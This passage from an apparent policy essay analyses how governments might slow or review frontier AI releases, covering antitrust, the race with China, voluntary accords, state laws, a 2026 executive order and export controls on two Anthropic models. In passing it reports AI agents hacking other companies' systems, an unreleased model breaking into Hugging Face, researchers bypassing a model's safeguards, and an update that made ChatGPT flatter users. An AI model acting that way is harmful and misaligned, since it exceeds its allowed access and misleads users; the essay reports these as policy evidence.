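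Antitrust experts were mostly skeptical too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

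Guidance is a better first step than an antitrust exemption, which could let the leading companies discuss launch dates and prices in the name of safety. The Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, as Lawfare has suggested. But their guidance would not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at specified danger levels, stopping would not be a conspiracy because they would be obeying the law.

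### If China does not slow down

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the main objection to a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

This objection is strong. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a one-year pause could erase their lead. A Chinese company might then be the first to build a dangerous model, and American evaluators, courts and legislators would have no power over it. Favaro and Clark concede that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, so promises to pause would be hard to check. A country that cheated could take the lead while the others waited.

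*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. He supports three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security. His reply is a good answer for short delays, but it does not justify a delay of several years. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead he describes, and some of that time goes into making the most advanced models harder for China or anyone else to steal.

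Lifland thinks developers need many years to make superintelligence safe, so a slowdown in the United States alone can't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. This plan would at least test Bessent's assumption that China won't stop. But pausing first would use up part of the American lead before China had promised anything, and if the Chinese government doubted American intentions, it might use the time to catch up.

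China's chatbot rules offer limited evidence about whether it would cooperate with a joint slowdown. Chinese companies go through a government check before offering many chatbots to the public, so Beijing is willing to slow its industry when it sees a political risk. But those rules don't restrict training and testing inside a company, which a pause would have to cover.

Any agreement would depend on verification. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that rivals can build a verification system, but they note that arms-control regimes took decades to develop. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a United Nations process that would use arms-control experience to design verification for countries that don't trust each other.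 Under the proposal, a body with international legitimacy could certify the most dangerous AI systems and restrict them where necessary.

Talks among nearly 200 countries would probably be too slow for the risks Amodei describes, some of which he expects within 6 to 12 months. The United States and China could start with a narrower agreement to inspect large data centers, since the biggest training runs need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would still have to tell whether a data center was training a new model or serving customers, because the same chips can do both. The petition's request makes sense partly because of this difficulty, since governments can develop and test inspection methods before they agree on whether to slow down.

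### Who would benefit from a slowdown

Established companies could also use a slowdown to protect themselves from newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing approval rules so expensive that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market. The article objects to Amodei's proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and to restrictions on open-source AI. A company with billions in revenue can pay for evaluators and lawyers, while a start-up may have to give up. If the rules also stopped competitors from releasing stronger models, the leading companies could keep earning money from their existing models.

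This is a good argument against rules that apply to every developer, but a weaker one against a limit on only the most capable models. A pause at the frontier would let smaller companies catch up, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing to pause alone. Legislators can reduce the risk by exempting smaller models, as the state laws on frontier models do. They would have to raise the threshold over time, or the rules would cover models that had become ordinary.

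The companies' own behavior is another reason for doubt. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Karpf (2026) complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Anthropic sold the shares in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the six-week delay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

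A company's lobbying is better evidence of whether its warnings are false than the fact that it is racing. Economic models of AI races show that a company can race even if its warnings are true. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Fear of falling behind is a poor excuse for this, because mandatory audits would also apply to OpenAI's rivals. In reply to such criticism, OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

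Karpf also objects that the outside monitoring Amodei first proposed lacks the threat of serious government penalties, which is what makes bank supervision work. Amodei's November essay partly answers this. He now wants the law to require testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block a model's release, or even its training, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes giving companies that comply with the rules immunity from lawsuits.

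## Government review of frontier models before release

Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models revives an idea that Altman once supported. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Congress never created the agency. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

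Licensing is the strongest form of oversight before release, because a company can't release a model until it has a license. American governments have mostly used weaker tools, such as voluntary promises and disclosure laws, though in June 2026 the Trump administration forced a developer to withdraw two models it had already released. These tools can slow a race only if they reduce the advantage a company gains by cutting tests short to release before its rivals, and most of them barely reduce it.

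### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would make sure their AI products were safe before releasing them. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies made commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

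Along with the July promises, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced an executive order and plans for bipartisan legislation. President Biden's October order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Aletihad, 2026), and Congress never passed the legislation. The July promises set no minimum period for testing, so ten months after making them, OpenAI could limit its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to a single week without clearly breaking them.

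The companies made a second set of promises on September 29, 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that a company should set up for its frontier models:

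1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

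The accord has no legal force, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Outside auditing is the most useful of the four layers, but none of them requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or delay a release because of them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could benefit from strict standards. California's chatbot law at least requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

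State attorneys general could still sue a signatory that ignored the accord, arguing that it had deceived its customers. Eight of them already make that argument about OpenAI's pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. But a lawsuit is a slow and uncertain penalty, and it may do little to deter a company from skipping an audit before next week's launch. Developers that didn't sign, including all the Chinese ones, have made no such promises.

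Many Americans seem to want more than this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump told reporters he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Within days he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who opposes a pause. Creating such a group gives the government no new legal power over releases.

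### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

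These laws make some of a developer's promises enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks California's law. But the company writes the framework, and can change it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change. OpenAI's framework includes a clause that lets the company weaken safeguards in response to a rival, and a state that enforces the framework has to accept that clause too.

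Legislators in California and New York tried to enact stronger laws. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature approved a similar ban in June 2025 but dropped it in negotiations with Governor Hochul. Each company therefore still decides whether its model is safe enough to release.

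The state fines are too small to change that decision. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. If breaking the rules earned that company one extra day's revenue, it would gain about $27 million and be fined at most $1 million for a first violation. The European Union could fine the same company up to $300 million under the AI Act. The company probably worries more about bad publicity and private lawsuits than about the state fines.

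### Thirty days' access for the government

The federal government was already testing some models before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models too, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported.

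Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, made government review more urgent. Trump responded by signing an executive order on June 2. An earlier draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while the companies wanted 14, according to Aletihad. Trump had pulled that draft over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Politico called the reduction to 30 days the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

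The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to set up a review process. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access, then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get the model early. Hospitals, banks and utilities could use that time to fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals get a similar tool.

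Under the order, developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model to trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer. News reports, including AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), described this only as access before public release. A developer could offer two days or none, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

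The review also covers only one kind of danger, hacking. A model could pass every NSA test and still give a suicidal teenager the replies that the Raines attribute to ChatGPT.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all praised the order, probably in part because it required nothing of them. Morrison Foerster lists practical reasons to take part, such as building credibility with security agencies and influencing who becomes a trusted partner. But if a developer waits 30 days and its rival does not, the developer loses a month of sales and publicity, so the order does not solve the collective-action problem.

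Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. But another article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that Trump could not have made review mandatory without either an existing statute that allowed it or a new law from Congress.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

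Ten days after signing the order, the administration used an existing statute against Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that cited national security powers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the letter, which ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model. The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

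Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

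Customers got both models back on July 1, after 19 days.

Export law can apply to a chatbot because it covers technology and software as well as goods, and because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Loveless gives the best case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners a hacking tool, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

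According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the law is a strained fit. Foreign users had at most potential access to answers the models hadn't yet generated, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access doesn't count as releasing technology. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered a model's weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

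The suspension may have been justified, because a delay of a few days could matter a great deal if a model can help criminals attack banks or power grids. But the government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew something the cybersecurity leaders didn't. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

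The lack of a threshold also makes review less effective at discouraging companies from rushing. A penalty discourages rushing only if careful companies are less likely to suffer it. If officials may suspend any model after someone finds a way around its safeguards, and nearly every model has such weaknesses, a developer can't know how much protection extra testing would give it, and may conclude that good relations with the White House would protect it better.

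### Licensing in practice

OpenAI seems to have taken note of what happened to Anthropic. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. The government had asked for this, and Altman called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public waited at least 12 days for a model OpenAI had planned to release openly.

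In his Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result licensing in practice. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the argument. No single step created a licensing system, but after the action against Anthropic, a developer could hardly treat a government request as optional. Officials were in effect deciding who could use a new model early and when the public could have it.

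Two cases are not many, and OpenAI might have agreed to a limited launch anyway, since it was already discussing its plans with the government. But a threat can work even if it is rarely carried out. Conner accurately describes the pressure on developers, although the system lacks some ordinary features of licensing. A company that applies for a license can normally read the requirements and appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

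De Mooy (2026) criticized the secrecy that week in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce a request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). According to Conner, it was still unclear by mid-October which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

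Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers and could let developers train their models to pass them. Neither risk justifies hiding which models need a review, how long it takes or who makes the decision.

### Proposals for mandatory review

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board that would get 45 days' access to a frontier model before its release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill the same day.

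A mandatory waiting period, unlike a voluntary one, would take away a company's option of releasing a model as soon as it is finished. Suppose company A finishes a model on March 1 and company B finishes a rival model on March 11. With a 45-day review, A can release on April 15 and B on April 25. A keeps its ten-day lead, so finishing first is still an advantage. But A can no longer gain time by testing for one week instead of six, because it has to wait until April 15 either way.

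With a 45-day wait, OpenAI's testers could have spent more than a month longer on GPT-4o. The company would still have had to use the time well, and it could have rushed earlier stages, such as training, to start the wait sooner. For the wait to help, it must start when reviewers receive the final version of the model. Otherwise, a developer could submit an unfinished version and change it during the review.

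The Senate draft reported in September would do more than give the government access to models. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan, developers would have a duty to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

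Giving the government power to block a model's release would reduce the gains from rushing more than a waiting period would. A company that rushes a dangerous model through training would gain little if the government then kept it off the market.

Senator Maria Cantwell has her own framework for binding rules. OpenAI has also called for mandatory testing. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company published a blueprint in June for a federal system that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

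OpenAI's position is at least partly consistent with Altman's warning in 2025, because a law can require a company to test a model without requiring government approval to release it. A company that wants to test for longer but fears falling behind its rivals also has a good reason to want a rule that binds all of them. But a testing requirement that leaves the release decision to the company would have less effect than the Senate draft, because the company could still release a model after a bad test result.

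| Tool | Can the government stop a release? | Effect on the gain from cutting tests short |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 promises and 2026 accord | No | Almost none |
| State frontier laws | No | Small, because fines are low |
| June 2026 order | Not under the order itself | None unless rivals also volunteer |
| Export controls | Yes, if a court would accept this use of the law | Unpredictable |
| Warner's bill | It could at least make a company wait | Large, for tests shorter than 45 days |
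| Senate draft | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Large, if the tests are good |

### The cost of delay

Critics of mandatory review usually object that it would help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on releases threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory in selling competing models. Lawfare adds that American limits on chip exports did not give the United States a lasting lead. Chinese models with openly available weights grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This growth shows that customers have alternatives to American models, but not that those alternatives are as capable, since price probably explains much of it.

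A review before release would cost American companies sales, but it would delay their research much less, because they could keep using the new model internally. It would therefore threaten the American lead less than a pause in training would. The delays would not add up from one model to the next if developers kept working during each review.

A review before release can't prevent accidents inside a company. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so a check before release would have come too late. The September accord is weak, but it at least covers training.

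Updates would also be difficult to review. Major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart, so a 45-day review of each would have taken up almost two-thirds of that time. Congress would have to exempt minor updates. But the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users was one OpenAI had considered minor, so an exemption might let similar problems through. A shorter review for updates, with the power to reverse them quickly, would probably work better than the same review period for new models and updates.

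### Who does the testing

Senate negotiators disagree about who should run the tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, whose researchers at CAISI already run voluntary evaluations of models.

Developers know their own models best and can pay experts more than the government can, but they also want to release their products. The NSA knows a lot about hacking but presumably much less about chatbot conversations with teenagers. The dispute over Fable 5 shows how much expertise matters, because officials and outside specialists disagreed about whether the same reported weakness was dangerous.

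A sensible arrangement would let CAISI set the standards and check the results, and have specialized groups such as METR do some of the testing. The government would still need enough skilled staff of its own to recognize a poor evaluation. Otherwise, reviewers might approve whatever a company gave them, and the company could advertise its model as government-tested.

### The risk of political misuse

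Government review also gives officials power over some of the country's most valuable companies. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory "choke point" will inevitably become a political tool for later administrations. The Center for American Progress, which generally favors more regulation, has a similar worry about the current administration. It suggests officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats the same status, or demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release.

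These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration has given people reasons to be suspicious. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026, months before the export controls. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reported. These facts don't prove that politics influenced the reviews, and the government delayed OpenAI's model too. But when the rules are secret, no one can check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

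The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure of any restriction, guarantee access to the courts and possibly give itself the power to overrule the president. Conditions on a model's political answers would raise serious First Amendment problems, which gives courts another way to limit abuse.

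Access to the courts won't help much unless it is fast. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, which is less time than an ordinary lawsuit takes to produce a ruling, and a company can lose many customers in 19 days. Congress should therefore give reviewers a firm deadline, after which a developer may release its model unless the government has explained in writing why it is too dangerous. If the government blocks a release, the developer should be able to get a court hearing within days.
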